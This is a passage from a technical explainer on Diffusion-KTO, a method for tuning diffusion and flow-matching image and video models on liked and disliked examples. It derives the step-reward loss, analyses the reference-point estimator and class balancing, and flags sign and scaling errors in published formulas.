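where $Z(s)$ plays the part of DPO's unknown constant $Z(c)$. Yang and colleagues state the relation without the last term. Their proof treats $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)\exp(Q^*(s,a)/\beta)$ as a probability distribution, although nothing makes it add up to one.

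The missing term, $\beta \log Z(s)$, measures how promising the noisy image already is, whatever the model does next. The log-ratio alone measures how good a step is compared with what the reference model would typically do from the same noisy image. In D3PO, both images of a pair start from the same random noise, so the term cancels at the first step. It no longer cancels once the two chains separate. Diffusion-KTO uses the relation without this term and has no second image to cancel it against. Its reference point could remove the term only if it were computed separately for each noisy image.

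D3PO makes two further substitutions, and Diffusion-KTO inherits both. The relation holds for the best possible policy $p^*$, but training uses the current model $p_\theta$ instead, as DPO does. Since nobody rates half-finished images, Yang and colleagues also assume that if a person prefers an image, every step that led to it was better than the corresponding step of the other image. They compare this to game-playing programs that credit every move of a won game. The assumption is crude, because when an image has a good composition but a badly drawn hand, only a few steps may have caused the fault. It also multiplies the training data, since one judgment labels every step.

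The short form worked in practice. Yang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on choices between two images per prompt, then had people judge images for 300 prompts. Judges preferred D3PO's image 55.7% of the time, the original model's 14.7% of the time, and the image from a model fine-tuned only on the preferred images 11% of the time. In another test, they generated seven images at a time from the prompt "1 hand" and marked the deformed ones. Each mark applied to a single image, but D3PO's loss compares two images, so it can use such marks only by pairing a deformed image with an undeformed one.

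### Putting one step through the utility curve

Li and colleagues removed the need for a second image by passing the value of a step through KTO's utility curve $U$. Their objective is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,t}\left[\,U\!\left(w(x_0)\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)} - Q_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)\right)\right]$$

Here $w(x_0)$ is $1$ for a liked image and $-1$ for a disliked one, $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference point, and $U$ is the sigmoid in their main experiments. For each image they draw a single noise level $t$ at random.

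Diffusion-DPO also trains on one random step, but its loss curve is convex, which guarantees an upper bound on the whole-image loss. Diffusion-KTO's sigmoid is not convex throughout, so applying it to each step and then averaging can give a value above or below the whole-image KTO loss. Diffusion-KTO is therefore better understood as a new objective, defined step by step, than as an approximation to KTO on finished images. Li and colleagues state in the published paper's checklist that the paper contains no new theoretical results, so the support for the method comes from its experiments.

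Diffusion-KTO also changes the states and actions over which the expectation is taken. The value of a step is defined for states the trained model reaches while generating and actions it takes there. D3PO follows this definition, since it generates its own images and trains on the steps that made them. Diffusion-KTO instead adds noise to images from the dataset, as Diffusion-DPO does, and the model may rarely reach these noisy images on its own. Other models generated the images in Pick-a-Pic, so when Stable Diffusion 1.5 trains on a disliked image, it may be learning to avoid a mistake it does not make.

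### From two Gaussians to two squared errors

Li and colleagues leave the objective in terms of log-ratios. To compute it, one needs the formula for a Gaussian step. The trained model and the reference model each take a step with a predicted mean, $\mu_\theta$ or $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and both use the same variance $\sigma_t^2$. Because the variances match, the constants in front of the two Gaussians cancel, which leaves

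$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)} = \frac{\lVert x_{t-1}-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert^2 - \lVert x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

The log-ratio is positive when the trained model's mean is closer to $x_{t-1}$ than the reference model's. Each mean depends on the network's guess at the noise:

$$\mu_\theta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\right)$$

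where $\alpha_t$ is the fraction of the signal's variance that survives noising step $t$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of these fractions up to $t$.

The remaining unknown is $x_{t-1}$, which the model did not generate. Training does supply the clean image $x_0$ and the noise $\epsilon$ that turned it into $x_t$, and together these determine how $x_{t-1}$ is distributed. Its mean is given by the formula above with the true noise $\epsilon$ in place of the network's guess. Setting $x_{t-1}$ to this mean gives

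$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)} \approx \omega_t\Big[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert^2 - \lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\rVert^2\Big], \qquad \omega_t = \frac{(1-\alpha_t)^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\alpha_t\,(1-\bar\alpha_t)}$$

The bracket is the step reward $r_t(x_0)$ from Diffusion-DPO. Using the mean ignores the random scatter of $x_{t-1}$ around it. This scatter would cancel exactly if the log-ratio were simply averaged, but it affects the result here because the loss applies a nonlinear function to the log-ratio before averaging.

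The last approximation is to drop $\omega_t$ and fold its typical size into $\beta$. *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) makes a similar simplification in deriving Diffusion-DPO, by treating a ratio of variances as 1. For Stable Diffusion's noise schedule, with the common choice $\sigma_t^2 = 1-\alpha_t$, $\omega_t$ is about 0.5 at the lowest noise level, falls to 0.007 by level 100 of 1,000, and stays between 0.003 and 0.007 after that. Dropping it is therefore a mild change for nine-tenths of the noise levels, but at the lowest ones it removes a large extra weight on the finest details.

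The loss that results is

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\sigma\Big(w(x_0)\big(\beta\, r_t(x_0) - Q_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\Big)\right]$$

### The training loop

One update then goes as follows. The settings are those that Li and colleagues used for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

1. Before training starts, copy the model and freeze the copy as the reference model.
2. Choose between the liked and the disliked images at random, taking the liked ones with probability 0.8, and draw an image and its prompt from the chosen group. Repeat until the batch has eight images.
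3. Convert each image to its compressed code. Draw a noise level $t$ and random noise $\epsilon$ for it, and mix the two to get $x_t$.
4. Have both networks predict the noise from the same $x_t$ and the same prompt, and compute the squared error of each. Keep gradients only for the trained network.
5. Subtract the trained network's error from the reference network's error and multiply by $\beta = 5000$. This is the reward.
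6. Subtract the reference point $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is estimated from the batch and treated as a constant.
7. Reverse the sign if the image is disliked, and apply the sigmoid to get the utility.
8. Change the trained network's weights to raise the average utility of the batch, and return to step 2.

Li and colleagues ran 10,000 updates on four graphics cards, using the Adam optimizer at a learning rate of $10^{-7}$. That makes 80,000 draws from a pool of about 928,000 images, so most of the images were never used, and most of those that were used appeared at only one noise level.

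Each image needs one pass through each network, plus the gradient computation for the network being trained. In D3PO's experiments, by comparison, the model first had to generate every training image in 20 denoising steps.

### A worked example

Suppose the reference point is zero and $\beta$ is 5000. On one noisy image, the trained model's error is 0.1000 and the reference model's is 0.1002. The trained model removes the noise slightly better, so the step reward is $0.1002 - 0.1000 = 0.0002$, which becomes 1.0 when multiplied by $\beta$. The image's utility is $\sigma(1.0)$, or 0.73, if it is liked and $\sigma(-1.0)$, or 0.27, if it is disliked.

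The update follows from the slope of the sigmoid. With $u$ for the utility, the gradient of the loss on one image is

$$\nabla_\theta L = w(x_0)\,\beta\,u(1-u)\;\nabla_\theta\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\rVert^2$$

For a liked image, this is the ordinary denoising update multiplied by a weight. For a disliked image, the update is reversed, which makes the network worse at removing the noise. In the example, $u(1-u)$ is 0.20 under either label, so the two updates are equal in size and opposite in direction.

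The curve flattens after very small changes. If the trained model's error on a liked image falls to 0.0992, an improvement of 1%, the reward is 5 and the push drops to less than 3% of its initial strength. The push weakens equally for a disliked image once its error rises to 0.1012. This limit matters most for disliked images, because simply reversing the training would keep making the network worse without end.

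Both networks see the same noisy image, so most of the random variation in their errors cancels in the subtraction. With different noise for each network, differences this small would be useless, since denoising error varies by far more than 0.0002 from one draw to the next. The step reward is still a weak signal about the finished picture. Kang and colleagues found that the released Diffusion-KTO model gave the preferred image the higher step reward in only 50.7% of 5,000 pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance.

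### Scale and sign

The errors in this example are averages over all the numbers in the compressed code, and all constant factors are absorbed into $\beta$. Strictly, $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is a sum, and Stable Diffusion 1.5's code for a standard 512-pixel image has 16,384 numbers. With sums, the difference in error would be 3.3 instead of 0.0002, and a $\beta$ of 5000 would put every image on the flat part of the curve. A program that keeps the factor of one half from the Gaussian formula outside $\beta$ would compute a reward of 0.5 from the same two errors, so values of $\beta$ from different programs are not always comparable.

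This convention is also why $\beta$ is so much larger than the 0.1 typical of language models. One random step, multiplied by 1,000, can stand in for the whole chain. On that assumption, undoing the averaging and restoring $\omega_t$ turns a $\beta$ of 5000 into roughly 0.05 to 0.09 per unit of the whole image's log-probability ratio at all but the lowest noise levels, which is close to the language-model setting.

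A smaller error means a better model, so the reward has to be the reference model's error minus the trained model's. Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026), in *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, applied Diffusion-KTO to robot arms that fold clothes the way a particular user likes, with sequences of movements in place of images. Their printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, as does the formula for their own variant of the method. Taken literally, both would train the robot to get worse at the demonstrations the user liked and better at the ones the user disliked. They report that their robots learned the preferred folds, so the mistake is probably in the text and not in the code. They also leave the reference point outside the multiplication by the label, so it moves liked and disliked examples in the same direction.

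Anyone implementing the loss from a published formula can check its sign by making a small update on a single liked image. The trained model's error on that image, measured with the same noise before and after the update, should go down.

### Rewards are smaller at high noise

The method uses one $\beta$ for all noise levels. Kang and colleagues found that step rewards are much smaller at high noise, which makes a single $\beta$ less reasonable. They divided the noise levels into ten intervals and measured a trained model's step rewards on 500 image pairs in each.

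A likely reason is that a very noisy image consists almost entirely of the noise that the network has to predict. Both networks predict it nearly correctly, so their errors are small and can differ only slightly. A diffusion model also determines the layout and main objects of a picture at high noise levels and adds texture later. With a loss dominated by low-noise steps, the model may therefore learn more about texture than about matching the prompt. Restoring the exact factor $\omega_t$ would make the imbalance worse, because $\omega_t$ is largest at the lowest noise levels.

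In Diffusion-KTO, the imbalance also affects where rewards fall on the utility curve. If a typical reward for a liked image is 1.0 at low noise and 0.1 at high noise, its utility is 0.73 at low noise and 0.52 at high noise. The curve has begun to flatten at a reward of 1.0 but is still almost straight at 0.1, so the effect of a given $\beta$ depends on the noise level.

Kang and colleagues proposed two corrections. One is to draw high noise levels more often, with probabilities that shrink by a constant ratio of 0.9 toward lower noise. The other is to multiply the step reward by a weight that grows with the noise:

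$$\lambda(t) = 1 + a\cdot\mathrm{norm}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}(t)}}\right)$$

$\mathrm{SNR}(t)$ is the ratio of signal to noise at level $t$, $\mathrm{norm}$ rescales the values across noise levels, and $a$ is 1 or 2. The weight acts as part of $\beta$, which also keeps the trained model close to the reference model. Kang and colleagues warn that very small weights at low noise can ruin the model, and the 1 in the formula guards against this.

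The corrections were tested separately only on Diffusion-DPO. Drawing high noise levels more often lowered the average win rate against Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 69.4% to 67.8%. It had almost no effect (76.8% to 77.0%) when combined with another proposed change, updating the reference model during training. Adding the weight $\lambda(t)$ to that combination raised the win rate to 78.8%. So the weight seems to help a little and the sampling hardly at all. For Diffusion-KTO, the corrections were tested only together with the reference-model updates, so their benefit alone is unknown.

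### Flow-matching models

Many newer image and video generators use *flow matching* instead of noise prediction. The network learns a direction of travel from noise to data. With $s$ running from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean image), a training example is a point on the straight line between the two:

$$x_s = s\,x_0 + (1-s)\,\epsilon$$

The *velocity* along this line from noise to image is constant, $v = x_0 - \epsilon$, and the network $v_\theta$ learns to predict it from $x_s$. To generate an image, the program starts from noise and follows the predicted velocities.

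The natural step reward replaces the noise error with the velocity error:

$$r_s(x_0) = \lVert v - v_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_s,s,c)\rVert^2 - \lVert v - v_\theta(x_s,s,c)\rVert^2$$

The rest of the training loop stays the same, but the derivation does not carry over as neatly. A flow-matching model normally follows its velocities without adding randomness, so a step has no Gaussian distribution from which to compute a log-ratio. The velocity error replaces the log-ratio by analogy.

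The two kinds of error are nevertheless related. Rearranging the formula for $x_s$ gives $v = (x_s-\epsilon)/s$, so the squared velocity error equals the squared noise error divided by $s^2$. This multiplies the error by about 1.2 at $s = 0.9$, near the clean image, and by 100 at $s = 0.1$. Switching to velocities therefore shifts weight toward high noise, as Kang and colleagues' correction does, but far more strongly. The algebra does not show whether the rewards then come out even or lopsided the other way.

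In *CogPortrait*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) used KTO on a flow-matching video model. Their system animates a portrait photograph to match a voice recording and a set of facial keypoints, and its video generator starts from the open model Wan2.2. After ordinary training it still failed on unusual movements, so they collected 400 real clips of each of four kinds: large head turns, one-sided eyebrow movements, erratic gaze and rapid blinking. The head turns came from an existing dataset and the rest from 15 volunteers. They trained on 350 clips of each kind and kept 50 for testing, with no person in both sets.

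The real clips served as the liked videos. For the disliked ones, Feng and colleagues gave their own model the same photograph, audio and keypoints, and kept the results that moved the eyes or head inaccurately or no longer looked like the person. This addresses one weakness of training on Pick-a-Pic, because the disliked examples are mistakes the model itself makes. But the liked videos are filmed and the disliked ones are generated, so the model can raise its utility by learning any difference between real and synthetic video, even one unrelated to the quality of the movement. Since each disliked video shares its inputs with a real clip, the data would also have suited a pairwise method.

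They set $\beta$ to 625 and added the ordinary flow-matching loss to the KTO loss at equal weight. The printed KTO formula has no change of sign for disliked videos, so it works only if their weight is negative. On the difficult movements in the team's own benchmark, every measure improved:

| Measure | Without KTO | With KTO | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of eye landmarks from the real video | 0.0377 | 0.0311 | Lower |
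| Correct facial muscle movements (F1 score) | 0.847 | 0.912 | Higher |
| Match in the timing of those movements | 0.724 | 0.824 | Higher |
| Similarity to the person's face | 0.909 | 0.939 | Higher |
| Image quality (BRISQUE) | 34.3 | 31.0 | Lower |
| Face quality (DSL-FIQA) | 0.531 | 0.557 | Higher |

Without KTO, the system scored about the same as the best competing method on correct muscle movements (0.847 against 0.845), so its lead on that measure comes from the refinement. But the comparison does not isolate the KTO loss, because the refined model also received extra training with the ordinary loss and had access to 1,400 real clips of the same movements as the test. Fine-tuning on those clips alone might have produced part of the gain, and the ablation did not test this.

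## The reference point: what counts as a gain or a loss

The reference point $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the number that Diffusion-KTO subtracts from every reward before applying the sigmoid. When it is zero, a liked image counts as a gain if the trained model removes noise from it better than the reference model does. When it is positive, the trained model has to outperform the reference model by a margin.

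The margin is meant to remove credit for improvement unrelated to taste. Suppose training makes a model better at denoising all pictures, so that the rewards of liked and disliked images both rise from 0 to 2. If $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}$ stays at 0, the utility of a liked image rises from 0.50 to 0.88 and that of a disliked image falls from 0.50 to 0.12. Li and colleagues draw liked images 80% of the time, so the average utility rises to 0.73, although the model has not learned to tell the two kinds apart. If $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}$ also rises to 2, every utility stays at 0.50, and only a difference between the rewards of liked and disliked images can raise the average.

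The updates do not cancel the shared part in this way, because $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}$, like KTO's $z_0$, is treated as a constant when the method computes them. If a shared improvement raises the rewards and $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}$ together, every image stays at the steepest point of the curve. Because there are four liked draws for each disliked one, the updates then keep pushing toward general improvement at full strength. If $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}$ had stayed at zero, the push would have dropped to 42% of its maximum. Passing the gradient through the reference point would cancel the shared part, but Ethayarajh and colleagues block that gradient to keep training stable.

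The reference point mainly determines which images the model learns most from. Take a liked image with a reward of 2 and a disliked one with a reward of $-2$. With $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}$ at 0, they affect the model's update equally. With $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}$ at 1, the liked image is 1 away from the steepest point of the loss and the disliked image is 3 away, so the liked image has more than four times the effect. A positive reference point therefore lets liked images influence training for longer, while disliked ones lose their influence sooner.

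### How KTO estimates the reference point

To avoid generating new outputs at every update, Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate $z_0$ from the ones already in the batch:

1. Take the $m$ examples that one processor handles together, with prompts $c_1, \ldots, c_m$ and outputs $x_1, \ldots, x_m$.
2. Shift the outputs by one place, so that $c_1$ goes with $x_2$, $c_2$ with $x_3$, and $c_m$ with $x_1$.
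3. Compute the log-ratio of the trained model to the reference model for each mismatched pair.
4. Average the log-ratios, and replace the average with zero if it is negative.

$$\hat z_0 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\frac{p_\theta(x_{i+1}|c_i)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{i+1}|c_i)}\right), \qquad x_{m+1} = x_1$$

All $m$ examples share the resulting estimate. The shift needs at least two examples per processor, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives the same requirement for its widely used KTO program. That program also offers a variant of the loss that doesn't use the estimate.

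Using the original pairs would save a pass through the model, but their log-ratios tend to be unusually large because people often chose those outputs for the dataset as especially good or bad examples. A mismatched pair, such as a question about tax law with a recipe as its answer, wasn't chosen this way, so its log-ratio is a better sign of how the model has shifted on text in general.

The estimate is still biased. Training can make the wording of disliked answers less probable after any prompt, which lowers the mismatched log-ratios and makes the estimate too small. Replacing negative averages with zero raises the estimate but reduces its variation between batches. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that people's reference points are also biased, because people give too much weight to outputs they have recently judged. Even if that is true, the two biases may differ in direction or size.

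The KTO authors advise setting $z_0$ to zero only when the reference model has already had supervised fine-tuning on the same liked outputs that KTO will use. The estimate then soon approaches zero anyway, and skipping it saves computation. Otherwise, they say the estimate is necessary. Li and colleagues started from Stable Diffusion 1.5 without first fine-tuning it on the liked images, so by this advice Diffusion-KTO needs an estimated reference point.

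### The version for denoising steps

Li and colleagues define the reference point as $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two models' denoising steps:

$$Q_{\mathrm{ref}} = \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(a|s)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)\big)$$

They say they estimate it as KTO does, but the estimator they print has no $\beta$:

$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum \log\frac{p_\theta(a'|s')}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(a'|s')}\right)$$

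The omission matters because their $\beta$ is 5000. If the correct reference point is 0.4, the printed formula gives 0.00008, and subtracting that from rewards of around 1 has no visible effect.

The likely cause is a copying error. Bakshi (2024), in *Paper Math*, quotes an early draft of KTO in which the same expression estimates only "the KL term". Li and colleagues put $\beta$ in front of that term when they state the KTO loss. It is unclear from their paper whether the code that trained their model did this multiplication, so anyone reusing the released code should check that $\beta$ multiplies the batch average before the subtraction.

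*Direct Distributional Optimization for Provable Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2025) has a similar mismatch in its statement of KTO's loss, where the scaling factor multiplies the log-ratio but not the KL divergence. With a scaling factor of 0.1, which is typical for language models, the reference point would be ten times too large. Unlike Diffusion-KTO, the paper's method minimizes the loss for finished images directly, with the full KL divergence inside the sigmoid, and then adds a correction term to the pretrained model.

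Li and colleagues describe the mismatched examples only as unrelated pairs of states and actions. The sensible reading is to keep each noisy image and give both networks another image's prompt. (Replacing the next, slightly cleaner image with one from a different picture would produce a step that neither network could plausibly take, and the log-ratio would be large and close to random.) With the prompts swapped, the estimate becomes

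$$\hat Q_{\mathrm{ref}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\beta}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_t\big(x_0^{(i+1)},\, c^{(i)}\big)\right)$$

where $r_t$ is the step reward, now computed with the wrong prompt.

Each of the four graphics cards held two images. If each card computes its own reference point, $m$ is 2 and the two images swap prompts. An average of two rewards varies only 29% less than a single reward. The two images also have different noise levels, so a reference point estimated mostly from a nearly clean image may apply to one that is nearly all noise.

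The clamp turns this noise into an upward bias. Suppose the mismatched rewards follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the correct reference point is 0. The clamped average of two rewards is 0 half the time and positive otherwise, so its mean is 0.28. With eight rewards, the mean is 0.14. The reference point therefore depends partly on how many images fit on a GPU.

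An error in $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}$ does limited damage because it changes only the size of an update, and the label alone sets the direction. For an image whose reward equals the correct reference point, an error of 1 shrinks the update by about a fifth.

### The exact divergence of a step

For a diffusion model, the KL divergence of a single step has a simple formula, so there is no need to estimate it from mismatched pairs. It is the average of the Gaussian log-ratio derived earlier, taken over next images that the trained model itself chooses. Such an image is $x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta + \sigma_t z$, where $\mu_\theta$ is the trained model's predicted mean, $\sigma_t^2$ the variance that both models share, and $z$ standard Gaussian noise. Substituting this gives

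$$\frac{\lVert \mu_\theta-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert^2 + 2\sigma_t\, z\cdot(\mu_\theta-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

The term with $z$ averages to zero, which leaves

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\lVert \mu_\theta-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2} = \omega_t\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert^2$$

Here $\omega_t$ is the same weight as in the log-ratio. If we absorb it into $\beta$, as the method does for rewards, the exact reference point is $\beta\lVert \epsilon_\theta-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert^2$. This uses two predictions the program has already made, and it needs no clamp because it cannot be negative.

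The batch estimate looks like a poor substitute, but the two quantities measure different things. Many combinations of clean image and noise could have produced a given noisy image. Write $\bar\epsilon$ for the average noise over all of them. The average step reward on that noisy image is then

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t] = \lVert \bar\epsilon-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert^2 - \lVert \bar\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\rVert^2$$

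If the trained model predicts $\bar\epsilon$ exactly, this equals $\lVert \epsilon_\theta-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert^2$, the exact divergence without its weight. If the reference model predicts $\bar\epsilon$ exactly, it equals the negative of that. So unlike the KL divergence, which measures how far apart the networks are, the batch estimate shows which one is better on the dataset's images.

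The batch estimate is better suited than the exact divergence to canceling shared improvement. If the trained model drifts in a useless direction, rewards fall overall, but the exact divergence grows and raises the reference point. The exact divergence also gives an odd result when computed on the same image as the reward. If the trained model predicts the noise in a liked image perfectly, the step reward and the exact divergence both equal $\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert^2$, so the perfect prediction counts as no gain.

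The exact version does have one theoretical advantage over a single number shared by a batch. It is specific to each noisy image, so it can cancel the unknown term $\beta\log Z(s)$ in the value of a step.

### What the clamp changes

Suppose the noisy image from the earlier worked example, which had a reward of 1.0, is in a batch whose mismatched pairs have an average reward of 0.4. Subtracting this average leaves 0.6, so the utility is $\sigma(0.6)$, or 0.65, if the image is liked and $\sigma(-0.6)$, or 0.35, if it is disliked. The subtraction therefore lowers the utility of a liked image and raises that of a disliked one. It also makes the gradient slightly larger, because 0.6 is closer than 1.0 to zero, where the sigmoid is steepest.

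If the mismatched pairs average $-0.4$ instead, the clamp holds $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}$ at zero and the utilities go back to 0.73 and 0.27.

| Average reward of mismatched pairs | $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | Utility if liked | Utility if disliked | Push, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 92% |
| $-0.4$, with the clamp | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 79% |
| $-0.4$, without the clamp | $-0.4$ | 0.80 | 0.20 | 63% |

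The clamp could hold the reference point at zero for much of a training run. If the reference model is already close to the best possible predictor on the mismatched pairs, almost any change makes the trained model slightly worse on them, so their average reward is negative. While the clamp holds, the reference point no longer centers the reward, which is the role Moletta and colleagues describe for it. Diffusion-KTO then only compares the trained model with the reference model on each image.

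The clamp also lets the reference point rise when every reward rises, but stops it from falling below zero when every reward falls. If all rewards drop to $-2$, every image moves onto a flatter part of the curve, where the slope is only 42% of its maximum. For the liked images, this weakens training just when their rewards most need to be raised.

### Evidence from language models

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO without $z_0$ on their 7-billion-parameter model. The score fell from 52.6 to 49.0 on the reasoning tasks of BBH and from 53.5 to 49.5 on the mathematics problems of GSM8K. It barely changed on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (58.6 to 58.5), or on the programming test HumanEval (30.9 to 30.7). KTO without a reference point still beat DPO on all four tests. The drops on BBH and GSM8K were less than half as large as those from replacing the sigmoid with DPO's concave curve in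 the same model.

The original work on images has no comparable result, because Li and colleagues varied the rule for labelling images, the share of liked images, $\beta$ and the utility curve, but not $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}$. If their program omitted $\beta$ from the estimate, their published results come from a model trained with practically no reference point.

The closest test on a diffusion model involves text. In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) applied KTO to LLaDA-8B-Instruct, which starts from a fully masked answer and fills in the words over several passes. The probability of a finished answer is impractical to compute here too, so they replaced it with a bound averaged over several random maskings. Their reference point was the average reward of the examples in the batch, each paired with its own prompt, and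 they did not clamp it. As in KTO, no gradient passes through the reference point.

They trained with and without this reference point at three settings. A language model then compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's, and ties counted as half a win.

| $\beta$ | Learning rate | Win rate without a reference point | Win rate with the batch average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 55.5% | 64.8% |
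| 0.1 | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 60.6% | 65.9% |
| 0.2 | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 57.4% | 64.7% |

A gain of 5 to 9 points at every setting is good evidence that a reference point can help a diffusion model. It isn't evidence for KTO's estimator specifically, because Jindal and colleagues never compared against mismatched pairs. They also prove that if a whole batch shares one reference point, using the average leaves the least random-sampling noise in the centered rewards, but a lower-variance estimate doesn't guarantee a better model.

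Their recipe would need care in Diffusion-KTO, because an average over the original pairs depends on the mix of labels. Suppose liked images have a reward of 2 and disliked ones $-2$. In a balanced batch the average is 0, and both kinds get equal weight. With 80% liked images the average is 1.2, and each liked image gets nearly six times the weight of each disliked one. Liked images are also drawn four times as often. With only two images per card, subtracting the average leaves each image with half the difference between the two rewards, so the loss function compares two unrelated images. Even if both are liked, the one with the lower reward counts as a loss.

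### Updating the reference model

Kang and colleagues changed the reference *model* during training, which has a different effect from changing the reference point. Changing the reference point shifts all rewards in a batch by the same amount and leaves the model tied to its starting weights. Replacing the reference model changes how the rewards are measured. When the trained model's weights become the new reference model, every step reward becomes zero, every image returns to the steep part of the curve, and the trained model can move as far from the new reference model as it did from the old one.

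They updated the reference model during training because work on language models had found that freezing it flattens the loss and limits how far training explores. They first copied the trained weights into the reference model every 32 updates, with no limit, and the trained model could no longer generate plausible images. They argue that a deteriorated reference model no longer constrains the trained model.

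A second penalty tying the trained model to its original weights would have prevented this, but Kang and colleagues expected it to hinder exploration. They limited the reference model instead:

1. Every $\tau$ updates, copy the trained weights into the reference model.
2. Measure how far the reference model has moved from the original pretrained model, using a small sample of liked images from the batch.
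3. Once the distance passes a threshold $\delta$, freeze the reference model for the rest of training.

They used a threshold of 0.005 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.003 for the larger Stable Diffusion XL. They also tried resetting the reference model to the original weights at the threshold, which helped only a little.

The distance in the second step is the absolute difference between the two models' denoising losses. Kang and colleagues derive it as an approximation to the KL divergence and take the absolute value because the approximation can be negative. Two networks can have equal losses on a set of images and still make quite different predictions, a weakness this distance shares with the batch estimate of $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The squared distance between their predictions would need the same two passes, could never be negative, and would also detect drift that leaves the loss unchanged.

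Kang and colleagues trained Diffusion-KTO for 50,000 updates, five times as many as Li and colleagues, with batches of eight images. They set $\tau$ to 4,096, so they copied the weights at most 12 times. For the other methods, they used batches of 2,048 images and copied the weights every 32, 64 or 128 updates.

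## How much each liked or disliked image counts

The reference point shifts all the rewards in a batch together. How much one image counts relative to another depends on its label, how often training draws images with that label, and the slope of the utility curve at its reward.

### Turning comparisons into labels

Pick-a-Pic contains comparisons between images, so Li and colleagues had to derive a label for each image. They call an image liked if it won at least one comparison and disliked otherwise, which gives 237,530 liked and 690,538 disliked images. They also tried a stricter rule, under which a liked image must have won every comparison, but it did worse.

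The way users compared images suggests why. The application replaced the loser of each comparison, so, ties aside, a disliked image is one that lost its only comparison. It may be a good picture that was compared with a better one. The opposite error occurs when a user chooses between two bad pictures and the less bad one becomes a liked image.

The dataset has 851,293 comparisons with a winner and a loser. If Li and colleagues used them all, disliked images lost 690,538 of them, and images that had already won lost the other 161,000 or so. Roughly two-thirds of the liked images must then have eventually lost. The strict rule counts all of these as disliked, even an image that won ten comparisons before losing the eleventh. It keeps as liked only the 77,000 or so that were still on the screen when the user changed the prompt.

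The average liked image won 3.6 comparisons, but both rules give an image with one win the same label as an image with ten. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead turned each of their text comparisons into one liked and one disliked example. On Pick-a-Pic, an image with five wins and one defeat would then appear as a liked example five times and as a disliked example once. They call this conversion naive and expect a more complex one to do better. For ratings, they suggest setting a threshold between liked and disliked and giving extreme ratings more weight. The same could be done with counts of wins, but Li and colleagues tested only the two rules above.

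### Balancing the two classes

Pick-a-Pic has 2.9 disliked images for every liked one under this rule. If every image were equally likely to be drawn in training, 26% of the images drawn would be liked.

KTO corrects such an imbalance with its class weights. With $n_D$ liked and $n_U$ disliked examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues advise choosing the weights so that

$$1 \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \;\le\; \frac{3}{2}$$

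The fraction is the total weight of the liked examples divided by the total weight of the disliked ones. With ten disliked examples for each liked one, the rule would set $\lambda_U$ to 1 and $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. On Pick-a-Pic, it would put $\lambda_D$ between 2.9 and 4.4.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found this range by experiment, and it is only a rough guide. On UltraFeedback, split into equal numbers of liked and disliked answers, raising $\lambda_D$ from 1 to 1.33 lowered the score on the BBH reasoning tasks from 52.6 to 45.4, even though 1.33 is within the range. Raising it to 2 lowered the GSM8K mathematics score from 53.5 to 43.0. They suggest that liked examples should get the larger total weight because most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones. They say the opposite balance may work better when avoiding bad outputs matters most, as in preventing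 toxic text.

Diffusion-KTO leaves the class weights equal and changes the draws instead. Training takes a liked image with probability $\gamma = 0.8$ and a disliked one with probability 0.2, so the ratio of the totals is $0.8/0.2 = 4$, well above KTO's upper limit of 1.5. To stay within KTO's range, the liked share would have to be between 50% and 60%. The gap between individual images is larger still, because the liked draws fall on a smaller group:

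$$\frac{0.8\,/\,237{,}530}{0.2\,/\,690{,}538} \approx 11.6$$

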